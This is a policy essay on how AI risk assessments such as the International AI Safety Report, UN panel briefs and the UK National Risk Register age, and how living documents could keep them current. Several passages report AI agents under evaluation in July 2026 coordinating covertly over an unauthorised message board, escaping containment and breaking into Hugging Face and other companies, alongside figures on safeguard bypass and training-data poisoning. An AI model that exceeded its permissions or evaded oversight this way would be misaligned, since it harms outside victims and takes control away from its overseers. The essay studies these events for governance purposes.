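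Developers' own statements are not always a good substitute. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true of that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

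## Delay in annual international reports and the short updates between them

The International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year, and policymakers may use an edition until the next one replaces it. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count their own work among reviews that are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". The team published two Key Updates in 2025 to cover developments between editions, and the UN's scientific panel on AI now issues short briefs between its annual reports. These documents reach readers sooner but cover much less, and the Key Updates had fewer reviewers than a full edition.

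### How an edition is produced

The delay begins before drafting starts, because researchers have to finish and publish their studies. The biggest laboratory trial of AI and biology ended in August 2025, but its results came out only in February 2026. That was too late for the second edition, which uses evidence "published before December 2025".

Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, the month after the first came out, and lasted until July. More than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior scientists, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. Roughly 70 other people commented informally. The writers decided which comments to accept.

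The edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The production delay was therefore about nine weeks, slightly longer than the first edition's 55 days. This is quick for a document with so many reviewers, and the team could not shorten it much without cutting the review.

The annual reports are timed for international summits. The first edition came out shortly before one in Paris and the second shortly before one in India. This gives ministers a recent report when they meet, but the timing doesn't depend on how much AI has changed since the last edition.

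Much of the evidence is also older than the cut-off. Bengio and colleagues used a chart of results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how well AI systems could copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute had tested much stronger models by the summer of 2025, but it published those results in December, just after the cut-off. A chart of how companies use AI agents came from a survey dated December 2024, fourteen months before the report was published. The cut-off is the date of the newest evidence in an assessment, but readers can easily mistake it for the date of all the evidence.

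### Results that arrive before publication

OpenAI's early results for o3 came out between the first edition's cut-off in December 2024 and its publication in January 2025, which is why Bengio added his note at the front. The experts had already finished their review by then, and if the chapters had been revised, they would have had to review them again.

The note was a sensible remedy, but it didn't go through the judgments one by one. Someone who opened the report at the chapter on cyber attacks would have found the December text unchanged and might have missed the warning.

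Something similar happened with the second edition. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks "lasting just over two hours", which matches METR's August 2025 result for GPT-5. On 19 December, after the cut-off but six weeks before the edition came out, METR added a result of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, more than double the GPT-5 figure. Bengio's foreword doesn't mention the newer result.

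A higher score on a familiar measure is less surprising than o3's success on a test that many experts had thought out of reach, so the case for a note was weaker this time. But a reader in February 2026 could not tell from the edition that its main figure for AI agents was already out of date. The chair can't write a note about every new model, and without a rule for choosing which results to cover, the choice depends on how striking a result looks in the final weeks.

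### How the 2026 edition has aged

The edition's statement that agents could "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks appears to be based on a figure later in the text, 25 minutes at 80% success. That figure again matches GPT-5.

On 20 February, 17 days after the edition came out, METR published a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about 18% of its horizon at 50%, and the same ratio would give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over two hours at 80%. METR's estimate was very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, would give almost an hour at 80%. So the edition's half-hour figure was probably too low by a factor of about four within three weeks of publication.

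The statement is still true, because an agent that can do two-hour tasks can also do half-hour ones. It has aged in the same way as the UK's 2023 remark that models had "some ability" to troubleshoot experiments. A reader who takes half an hour as the limit will badly underestimate what agents can do, although the authors never called it a limit.

The statements about what AI can't do have aged worse. Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days. They also projected that by 2030, at the current rate of progress, AI would complete well-specified software tasks that take a human engineer several days. By November 2026 the newest models were completing tasks that take a human about a working week, although perhaps less reliably than Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

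The projection was reasonable given the seven-month doubling time it was based on. At that rate, a horizon of 25 minutes would reach two eight-hour working days in about three years, in 2028. Estimates that cover only the period since 2024 give a doubling time of roughly four to six months, so a forecast based on the average since 2019 was probably too slow.

| Statement in the 2026 edition | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
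|---|---|---|
| Agents reliably do some half-hour coding tasks | A horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, 17 days after publication | Yes, but it greatly understates the best agents |
| AI can't independently carry out projects of several days | Week-long software tasks by November; a multi-day attack by agents in July | Not for well-specified software and hacking tasks |
| Task length doubles about every seven months | Four to six months since 2024 | Only as an average since 2019 |
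| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | The July 2026 incidents | Yes, as the edition defines the term |

Other parts of the edition have probably lasted better. It says that AI companies' pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a system will perform in real use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Results from 2026 support the first point, since agents that do well on METR's tests still do much worse on ordinary office work.

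### The July 2026 incidents and loss of control

The judgment that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control is the hardest to check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. The three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200 and the dates at 7 to 13 July.

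*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also got onto the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had all been among the reviewers of the 2026 edition.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The July agents arguably operated outside anyone's control for several days, but they didn't meet the second condition because people stopped them. The incidents therefore don't contradict the February judgment. Even a full loss of control in July would not have shown that the judgment was wrong when it was written, since it was about the systems available at the end of 2025.

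The incidents do weaken the authors' reasons. The authors wrote that agents lacked the capacity for "sustained autonomous operation", lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, but a group of agents pursued its own plan for days. They also observed that models that tried to escape oversight in laboratory tests had typically failed in basic ways or been caught, but in July agents broke into a real company.

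The edition lists three things that loss of control would require: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Its discussion of the environment focuses on where people deploy AI and what permissions they grant, for example in energy grids or financial systems. The July agents were in a test when they reached outside systems that nobody had given them permission to enter. A regulator who used the edition as a checklist would have focused mostly on deployment and might have paid too little attention to how developers contain their own tests.

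The UN panel examined the incident in its first thematic brief and used a broader definition of loss of control. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition doesn't require control to be difficult to regain. OpenAI evidently couldn't reliably constrain its agents in July, so the incident comes much closer to meeting the panel's definition than the edition's.

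Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so readers can easily miss the difference between the two. According to the February report, AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, the panel said that all three main conditions for it had come together in a real system. The change came partly from new evidence and partly from a new definition. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

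Two days after the brief came out, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called the agents "uncontrolled" and the dangers "real and imminent". The 2026 edition of the report he chairs had found no immediate risk of loss of control from current systems. The speech is not an update to the report, because no panel of national nominees reviewed it. It also called for governments to license the most advanced AI and require liability insurance, while the report makes no policy recommendations. Governments still can't find out whether the group that wrote the report has changed its mind.

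### The Key Updates of October and November 2025

Bengio and his two lead writers wrote in Transformer that they had not waited for the second edition because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report" and policymakers needed timely evidence that still had the original report's standards and international backing. The Australian government's pages date the first and second Key Updates by Bengio and colleagues to 15 October and 25 November 2025.

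The first update mainly revised the January report's account of AI capabilities. Reasoning models like o3 had been new in January, but by October developers trained all major general-purpose models to reason in this way. Since the start of the year, the best systems' scores had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days.

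These gains came largely without bigger training runs. This matters for any rule that judges a model by the computing power used to train it, because a model can improve a lot while that number stays the same. The best models' success rate at reproducing real software flaws also reportedly rose from below 10% to almost 30% within the year.

They did not revise every assessment upwards. Success rates were still below 40% on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, and the authors found limited effects on the overall labour market. An update that included only new records would have misled readers.

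The second update covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 12 companies now had safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions the companies intend to use as their models improve. The number had more than doubled in 2025. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) added that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

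The update also reported that attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Other research showed that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Anyone relying on the January report would have needed this information to judge how far to trust the safeguards it described.

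Both updates were separate documents, so neither changed the wording of the January report. Readers had to compare them with the original to work out which of its judgments were out of date. The October update could have made this easier by listing the outdated sentences.

The updates kept part of the review process used for the full reports. Nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised on both the second update and the full edition. But Bengio and colleagues thank only three outside experts by name for commenting on the update, compared with about 70 informal reviewers for the 2026 edition. The Australian government also credits four Australian organisations with contributing. The second update is roughly an eighth as long as the 2026 edition, so each reviewer had far less to read.

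The timing of the updates was less helpful than their content. Readers of the January 2025 report waited more than eight months for the first update, and then the second update and a new full edition both came out within the next 16 weeks. All 11 members of the second update's writing group also worked on the 2026 edition, which came out ten weeks after that update with many of the same findings. An update in the spring of 2025, soon after reasoning models became common, would probably have helped readers more than the one in late November.

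No Key Update appears to have followed the second edition, although Bengio said at the launch of the second update that the aim was to "continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates", according to AAP. When the Australian government revised its pages on 1 June 2026, it still described the 2025 documents as the first and second "of 2 key updates". By early December, ten months after the second edition came out, readers apparently had no official correction to the half-hour figure and no account from its authors of how the July incidents affected their judgment on loss of control.

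One possible explanation is that the UN panel has taken over some of this work. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope so that it complements the panel, and Bengio now helps to lead both. But the panel has its own members and definitions, so readers can't use its briefs to find out which judgments in the international report are out of date.

### The UN panel's annual reports and thematic briefs

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dated 1 July 2026, covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and was ready for a UN meeting in Geneva the following week. The panel intends its next annual report to inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Between the two reports, it publishes thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues".

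The July incidents show why the briefs are useful. The agents' attack began six days after the preliminary report came out and one day after the Geneva meeting opened to discuss it. Without a brief, governments would have waited until 2027 for the panel's view. The panel published a brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended, as heads of government arrived in New York for the General Assembly.

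To meet that date, it released the brief as an "advance unedited version". It could also draw on the investigators' report of 26 August, and could not have written the same brief in July, when few of the facts were public. Even in September, accounts differed on basic points. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) placed the hack between May and July, whereas OpenAI treated only the week from 7 July as part of the incident.

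The choice of subject also drew criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned why the panel had started with this incident and framed it as a problem with AI agents. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary legal liability. They also objected to the brief's proposed solution and to the panel's lack of openness about how it works.

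The criticism of the framing is only partly fair. In its press release, the panel called neglected cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. It also pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, which are checks on organisations as much as on machines. But it said the graver concern was that training might give agents goals of their own, and a reader could reasonably think this drew attention away from what OpenAI should have done.

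Tucker and colleagues have a stronger argument about the choice of case. A full report has chapters on many risks, so readers can infer little about an incident's importance from its inclusion. When a panel devotes its first brief to a single event, readers will assume that the event matters more than the subjects left out. Short documents therefore need a published explanation of how the panel chooses subjects, much more than a report covering the whole field does.

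The second brief, published in November just before a summit in Barbados, covered how countries can build their ability to use AI, which shows that short documents are not always updates. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief's main finding is that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and that the results depend on investment in data, skills and institutions. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that people can get past safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

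This advice is useful, especially for countries without large AI companies, and most of it will still be true in a year. Like the first brief, this one was published for a meeting. No one except the delegates in Barbados would have lost much if the panel had put the advice in its May 2027 report instead. If the briefs always follow the summit calendar, an important development may have to wait when no summit is near.

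### What short updates gain and what they give up

The clearest benefit of the short updates is that they report results sooner. METR added its result for GPT-5 on 6 August 2025. The first Key Update reported it to policymakers 70 days later, and the 2026 edition reported it after 181 days. The result was still close to the best available when the Key Update came out, but by the time the full edition appeared, METR had published a much higher figure for a newer model.

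| | 2026 edition | Second Key Update | First UN thematic brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 February 2026 | 25 November 2025 | 21 September 2026 |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and risk management | Safeguards and risk management | One incident and related research |
| Review | National nominees, senior scientists, 18 companies, about 30 civil society groups, about 70 individuals | National nominees, senior scientists, three named commenters | Released before editing |
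| Main weakness | Capability figures out of date within weeks | Readers must compare it with the January report | Its definition of loss of control differs from the 2026 edition's |

The most obvious loss in a short update is breadth. In the second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues left society's ability to withstand and recover from AI-related harm to the full edition, although they counted it as the last of four layers of defence. Readers of the update alone would have learned about weaknesses in the first three layers but not how well the fourth might make up for them. The loss was small because the full edition followed within weeks, but it would be larger if updates replaced full editions.

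Less review matters more for some judgments than for others. A few specialists are enough to check an updated time horizon, its success rate and its margin of error. Informed people disagree about whether the July incidents brought the world closer to losing control of AI, because they differ on what those words mean as well as on the evidence. A small group can answer that question quickly, but critics will then dispute the answer, as they did with the UN brief within about two weeks.

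Consistency may be the hardest thing to preserve. A full edition can use one definition of loss of control and one standard for "reliably" in every chapter. Short documents written months apart by different authors tend to become inconsistent. For example, the first Key Update and the summary of the next full edition gave time horizons at different success rates. Short updates could largely avoid this by keeping the definitions of the last full edition, and by giving the old figure next to the new one whenever a definition has to change.

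The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports using short updates mainly for measured capabilities and serious incidents. Those parts of the international report went out of date soonest, and a year's delay does the most harm there. The report's account of safeguards changed more slowly, and questions such as loss of control benefit more from the broad review that a full edition gets. After an incident, a short update could give the established facts and identify the existing judgments they affect, leaving any change in the definition of a risk to the next full review.

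## Living documents and rolling revision

The publisher of a living document commits to revising its text as evidence arrives, whereas the Key Updates of 2025 left the text of the January 2025 report unchanged. This usually means rolling revision, in which the publisher revises different parts at different times rather than reissuing the whole document. Medical researchers have worked this way for about a decade and have learned a lot about how to do it and why it often fails.

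### How medical researchers keep a review up to date

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and weighs them by rules set in advance. In a living systematic review, the reviewers keep looking for new studies and add the relevant ones. Living guidelines apply the same idea to advice for doctors. According to *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, guideline writers often check for new research every month and update individual recommendations instead of the whole guideline.

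In *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (2024), Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues describe how they maintain a review of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes medical reviews, first published it in 2014, and it became a living review in 2020. Before the change, the team published plans setting out how often it would search for new studies, what would trigger an update and when it would consider stopping.

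A core team of three researchers meets every week. On the first working day of each month, an automated search collects new records from the main medical databases. Within a week, two people independently check which are relevant. The team then extracts data from any new study and assesses its quality, even if the team doesn't expect to change the review.

The team publishes a full update if new evidence changes what a result means, how certain it is, or which people and products are covered. For example, the first trial in pregnant women could be enough. Otherwise, the team adds the new studies to a public list and leaves the text unchanged.

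The team published three full updates over its first 30 monthly searches. In most months it had nothing to rewrite, but readers could see that someone had checked. Readers of the UK government's 2023 AI papers can't tell whether a judgment is unchanged because it still holds or because nobody has looked at it since.

Butler and colleagues aim to publish within three months of the search that triggered an update. They use "stopping rules" for evidence that arrives in the meantime. If a new study would change a main conclusion, for example by showing a new sign of serious harm, they halt publication and add it. With a rule like this, Bengio would have known what to do about OpenAI's late o3 results.

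### Australia's COVID-19 guidelines

The Australian guidelines for treating COVID-19 show how much work very frequent revision takes. A taskforce of health organisations began work in March 2020 and promised weekly updates. McDonald and Turner (2024), in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, report that the first version, in April 2020, had nine recommendations and the 74th, in May 2023, had more than 200. White, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Living methods for living guidelines*, give a higher count of over 130 updates, probably because they include minor ones.

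One information specialist searched for new evidence every day. This took about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021, including summarising results for colleagues. The job was manageable because the guidelines covered only treatment, so the specialist could concentrate on randomised trials, which are fairly easy to find.

On 15 July 2020, researchers running a large trial published their results on the drug hydroxychloroquine. The taskforce drew attention to the results in the version it published the next day, before it had formally revised its recommendation. Someone assessing AI risks could likewise attach a dated warning to a judgment as soon as a new result casts doubt on it, and rewrite the judgment later.

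Most of the work came after the search. *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) covers the taskforce's first five months. By late August 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, who supported more than 200 contributors and seven expert panels that had met 89 times. If a full-time week is 38 hours, the daily search took less than 4% of the staff's time. Automating it would therefore save little time compared with the time spent preparing the evidence and agreeing on what it means.

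The pace was exhausting. In the last round of interviews, people said they were still working until midnight, and one contributor called it "unrealistic" to expect something new every week. The taskforce kept publishing weekly but let some panels meet less often.

The team also became stricter about which evidence to process. At first, it included any study that compared treatments, because there were so few. As trials multiplied, it kept a watch list of those too small to change its advice. From July 2021, it ranked recommendations by clinical importance and by how likely new evidence was to change them, and rarely updated the lowest-ranked ones.

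The Australian government stopped funding the guidelines at the end of 2022. The evidence team shrank by two-thirds, and the taskforce retired the guidelines in August 2023. By then the team also had less to do, because the main search for trials was returning five or six records a day, down from a peak of 25 to 30 in 2021. Governments planning a living AI assessment shouldn't count on a similar slowdown, because developers keep releasing new models.

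New AI models also make old evidence less relevant, a problem that is less common in medicine. The closest parallel in the Australian case is the arrival of new COVID-19 variants. Trials had shown that some antibody drugs worked against earlier strains, but laboratory tests suggested that they did not neutralise the new ones. White and colleagues began to investigate using such tests to revise recommendations. AI assessors could similarly use quick tests of new models to mark the 2025 laboratory trial of AI and biology as possibly out of date, although those tests cannot replace a trial.

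### Living documents that nobody updates

The Australian guidelines were unusually well maintained. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked 25 reviews that Cochrane had published as living and found that 13 had no updates, eight had one, and only four had more than one. Six reviews had planned updates at fixed intervals of four to six months, but only one was updated on schedule.

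In the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention still described as living in June 2023, the review teams had dealt with 118 relevant trials. De Silva and colleagues found another 119 that the teams could have included. Some teams believed their conclusions still held, and they may have been right, because more studies don't always change an answer. But they had no easy way to tell readers this on Cochrane's website.

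Authors blamed a loss of funding, fading commitment after the emergency and the amount of weak research they had to read. Cochrane's editing also slowed. It published almost all the reviews submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the later ones that quickly. Across all versions, the median time from search to publication was 152 days, nearly three times the 55-day production delay of the first full International AI Safety Report.

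De Silva and colleagues warn that "zombie" reviews, which are living in name only, could damage trust in reviews that are still updated. One remedy is to let the "living" label expire. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the plan for a survey of such reviews, treats a review as no longer living if it has had no update within three times the planned interval. Under this rule, a government AI assessment with promised quarterly updates would lose the label after nine months without one. The rule works only if the publisher commits to an interval at the start.

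### The UK National Risk Register

Governments have tried several forms of rolling revision. The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes the most serious risks facing the country and rates each by likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, the government aligned the register with the classified assessment for the first time (UK government, 2023).

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to use what officials call a dynamic assessment process. They can revise the assessment of a single risk when the evidence changes, instead of reassessing every risk on a fixed cycle. In the foreword, the government wrote that this could happen "as frequently as needed".

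The public register has not come out more frequently so far. The 2025 edition was published on 16 January 2025, about 17 months after the previous one, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed 18 months later, on 14 July 2026. Officials may well be revising the classified assessment more often, but people outside government still have to wait for a new edition.

Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks to the 2026 National Risk Register and removed one, concerning Russian gas supplies. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists interference in democracy, a cyber attack on water infrastructure and a failure of digital systems among the additions. It also reports that the government raised the impact of losing drinking water to the highest level after further analysis suggested much worse effects on essential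 services.

Some of these changes took a long time to reach the public. The new entry on digital failure, published in 2026, builds on lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The 2025 foreword mentioned the outage, but the risk did not yet have its own entry.

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually does damage over many years. It assesses 26 such risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025. AI also affects the register's entries on sudden emergencies, because whenever officials update the register, those responsible for each risk have to show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. In the 2026 guide, for example, the government notes that AI can speed up cyber attacks and make them easier to launch.

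This is a sensible way to avoid confining AI to one chapter, but it suits some AI risks better than others. In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department. None of the seven risks added in July was a loss-of-control scenario. The new edition came out the day after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face ended, so it could hardly have taken it into account.

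That attack lasted a week and needed an immediate response, which fits the government's description of an acute risk much better than its description of a chronic one. The chronic label may also encourage slow reviews, since a harm that builds up over years doesn't seem to need an urgent update, even though the evidence about it can change quickly.

The government already estimates the likelihood of malicious acts over the next two years and of accidents and natural hazards over the next five, because malicious threats change faster. It could use an even shorter period for judgments that depend on what AI can do.

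### The US AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and described it as a living document. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations on managing AI risks, not an assessment of those risks.

NIST set out parts of the medical procedure in advance. It promised a version number showing whether a revision was major or minor, and a table listing the date and content of every change. It expected to hold a formal review, with outside comments, no later than 2028. It also planned to consider comments twice a year on the accompanying playbook of suggested actions.

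The framework's text changed much less than the word "living" suggests. NIST responded to the spread of generative AI in July 2024 by publishing a separate profile that applies the framework to it. Version 1.0 of the framework was still the current edition a year later.

This is less of a problem for guidance than for an assessment. Advice to assign responsibility for a system and test it before use doesn't become wrong when a better model comes out. A five-year wait for a formal review may be reasonable for such advice, but the UK's judgment that AI agents fail at most two-hour software tasks would have been out of date in less than half that time.

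The framework also shows that governments may revise a document for reasons other than new evidence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A version table would record such a change, but readers would also need to know whether NIST made it because of new research or a change in policy.

### Results published model by model

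The UK AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings as posts about individual models. A post about how a named model performed in a particular test remains accurate when a better model appears. It may no longer be a useful guide to what the best AI can do, but readers can see from the model's name and the date how old the evidence is.

The institute can also publish quickly, because it doesn't have to revise a whole report. In 2026, AISI blogged about the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI tested with its US counterpart. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

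Coverage is uneven, however. After the joint tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the blog lists no post on a single new model's capabilities until the one on Claude Mythos Preview, more than 15 months later. The institute had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, so most of its results reached the public only in combined form, if at all. The 2026 posts on individual models' capabilities are about cyber security and don't cover the latest model's knowledge of biology.

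Readers also have to combine the results themselves. In late October 2026, the top of the blog still linked to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. The institute had by then replaced that report's eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks, but a visitor who followed the link might not find out.

In a July 2026 post, the institute reported that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also gave the previous gap, six to ten months, so readers could see how much had changed. The institute could do the same in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by adding a dated note beside each figure that a later post replaces.

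| Practice | Promised schedule | What readers can see | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | No fixed interval | A new edition and a guide to the main changes | Seven risks added and one removed in 2026 |
| US AI Risk Management Framework | Formal review by 2028 | Version numbers and a table of changes | A separate profile in 2024; version 1.0 still current in mid-2025 |
| AISI's results for individual models | None | Dated posts | New results, but readers must combine them |

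### The date on the UK's 2023 papers

A list of changes is only useful if readers see it. The UK government's 2023 papers still carry the date 28 April 2025, which is misleading because the government only added an annex that day.

The government's publishing rules explain how this happened. According to *When should you add change notes?* (2013), a post for GOV.UK publishing staff, publishers can either mark a change as minor or write a public note about it, which changes the page's "updated" date. According to the software's documentation, *whitehall*, the public date depends on the latest major change, and publishers decide what counts as major.

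The change note accurately records the addition of the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* to the set of papers, and it follows the current advice in *Write change notes*, which tells staff to specify what has changed. But the new date also appears on the older papers in the set, while the note is on a separate page that introduces them. Someone who reaches the annex on generative AI from a search engine sees the date without the explanation.

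This has misled at least one commentator. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Safety and Security Risks of Generative AI to 2025*, a post written by ChatGPT-4o, presents the annex as the UK government's "April 2025 report". It also reports forecasts as findings. In 2023, the government predicted that criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI as quickly as everyone else, but in the post they are "already adopting" it. That may have been true by 2025, but the government hadn't reported it, and a reader would think officials had new evidence.

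Chatbots are likely to repeat this kind of mistake, because many people use them to summarise long official papers. The government could prevent much of the confusion by putting the evidence cut-off date at the top of each document. For the 2023 papers, this could be "Evidence to October 2023; new annex added April 2025".

### Objections to a text that keeps changing

Readers can't easily cite a text that may be different next week. Edits matter most when a regulator uses an assessment as a baseline, because they could change what companies have to do without anyone consulting those companies.

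Fixed versions solve most of this problem. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* sets out a plan for a living review in psychology that will use a journal's numbered versions, highlight new evidence and date every update. A regulator could cite version 3 of an AI assessment and then decide whether to adopt version 4. Old versions have to stay online for this to work, with a clear link to the latest one.

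Reviewer fatigue is a harder problem. The Australian taskforce found that contributors will accept an exhausting pace in an emergency. Cochrane's authors, however, lost interest as normal work resumed. An AI assessment would need its reviewers for years, and the national nominees who advise on the International AI Safety Report could not realistically meet every week to discuss it.

Publishers can reduce the work by deciding in advance which developments deserve attention. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, the plan for another living review, combines searches every six months with unscheduled updates after a major drug approval or an important trial. AI risk assessors could similarly search regularly and also update after events such as a serious incident. A small paid team could then revise measured results, such as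 time horizons, and call on the wider group only when a disputed judgment might change. This would still cost more than an annual report, and better software would bring only modest savings if, as in Australia, most of the effort goes into discussing the evidence.

Critics can also object that quiet edits erase the record of what a government used to believe. Publishers on GOV.UK decide which changes are minor, and according to the 2013 post, a minor change would leave no public trace. According to the same post, though, changing a single word can be substantive. In the UK's 2023 annex on generative AI, for example, changing "unlikely" to "highly unlikely" would roughly halve the stated probability. An assessment should therefore list every change to a judgment or its probability, however short the edit.

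Outside archives provide a check on this. An independent website, govukdiff's *UK Government advice update diffs*, has tracked changes to general government guidance and policy pages since February 2022. Readers can compare versions on such a site, but only if it covers the right page and they think to look. It can't show why an official made a change.

Deleting an expired judgment would also damage the record. Under the *GOV.UK content retention and withdrawal archiving policy*, a withdrawn page stays online beneath a notice that it is no longer current. A living assessment could treat single judgments the same way. For example, the 2023 sentence about agents getting stuck in loops could stay on the page, marked with the date it was withdrawn and the test results that contradicted it.

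None of these measures would stop someone from changing a judgment for political reasons. White and colleagues describe outside pressure on the Australian taskforce to accept weaker evidence for some recommendations but not others. The taskforce could resist because it had published its rules for choosing evidence. A government assessment may face more pressure, since the ministers who fund it may dislike its findings. Published rules would at least help readers see when a minister had removed a judgment even though the evidence had not changed.

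## How often a reference baseline would need updating

A publisher that commits to revising a reference baseline still has to choose how often to update it. The International AI Safety Report comes out in time for annual summits, and the UK's risk register has no fixed update interval. Neither document's timing depends on how long its judgments are likely to hold. A publisher can estimate how long each judgment will hold from the pace of AI progress and how much progress would make it false.

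### A formula for the interval

Suppose an assessor writes that AI models can't reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert an hour. At the evidence cut-off, the best model can reliably do 16-minute tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could in AISI's tests. The judgment then holds until that length has grown by a factor of 60/16, or 3.75. Call this factor k. If the length doubles every d months, the lifetime of the judgment in months is:

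lifetime = d × log₂(k)

Here log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to grow k-fold. Fourfold growth takes two doublings, so with a doubling time of eight months the judgment lasts 16 months.

Readers use each edition until the next one comes out. By then its evidence is as old as the production delay, L, plus the update interval, T. The judgment holds for that whole period only if T + L is no longer than its lifetime, so:

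T ≤ d × log₂(k) − L

This is an illustration, not an established standard. The table below applies it using AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks and a production delay of two months, roughly the delay for the first two full editions of the International AI Safety Report.

| Growth that makes the judgment false (k) | Lifetime if d = 8 months | Longest update interval | Lifetime if d = 4.7 months | Longest update interval |
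|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 months | 14 months | 9.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 6 months | 4.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 1.25 times | 2.6 months | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | None |

In the bottom right corner, the judgment goes out of date before the assessment is published, so no update schedule can keep it current. The publisher would have to produce the assessment faster or word the judgment differently, for example by reporting a dated test result instead of a limit on what AI can do.

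By the same formula, a judgment in an annual report with a two-month delay has to stay true through 14 months of progress. In that time, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about 3.4 times if it doubles every eight months, but almost eight times if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, an annual report written when AI can do half-hour tasks could just about say that AI can't do four-hour tasks, but couldn't safely say that about two-hour tasks.

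Shortening the production delay helps as much as adding editions, because each month saved adds a month to the interval between editions. If a judgment fails after one doubling, which takes 4.7 months, cutting the delay from two months to two weeks would extend the interval from 2.7 to 4.2 months. The publisher would have to keep most of the review, which is hard for an international report but easier for a table of test results.

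### How the assumptions can fail

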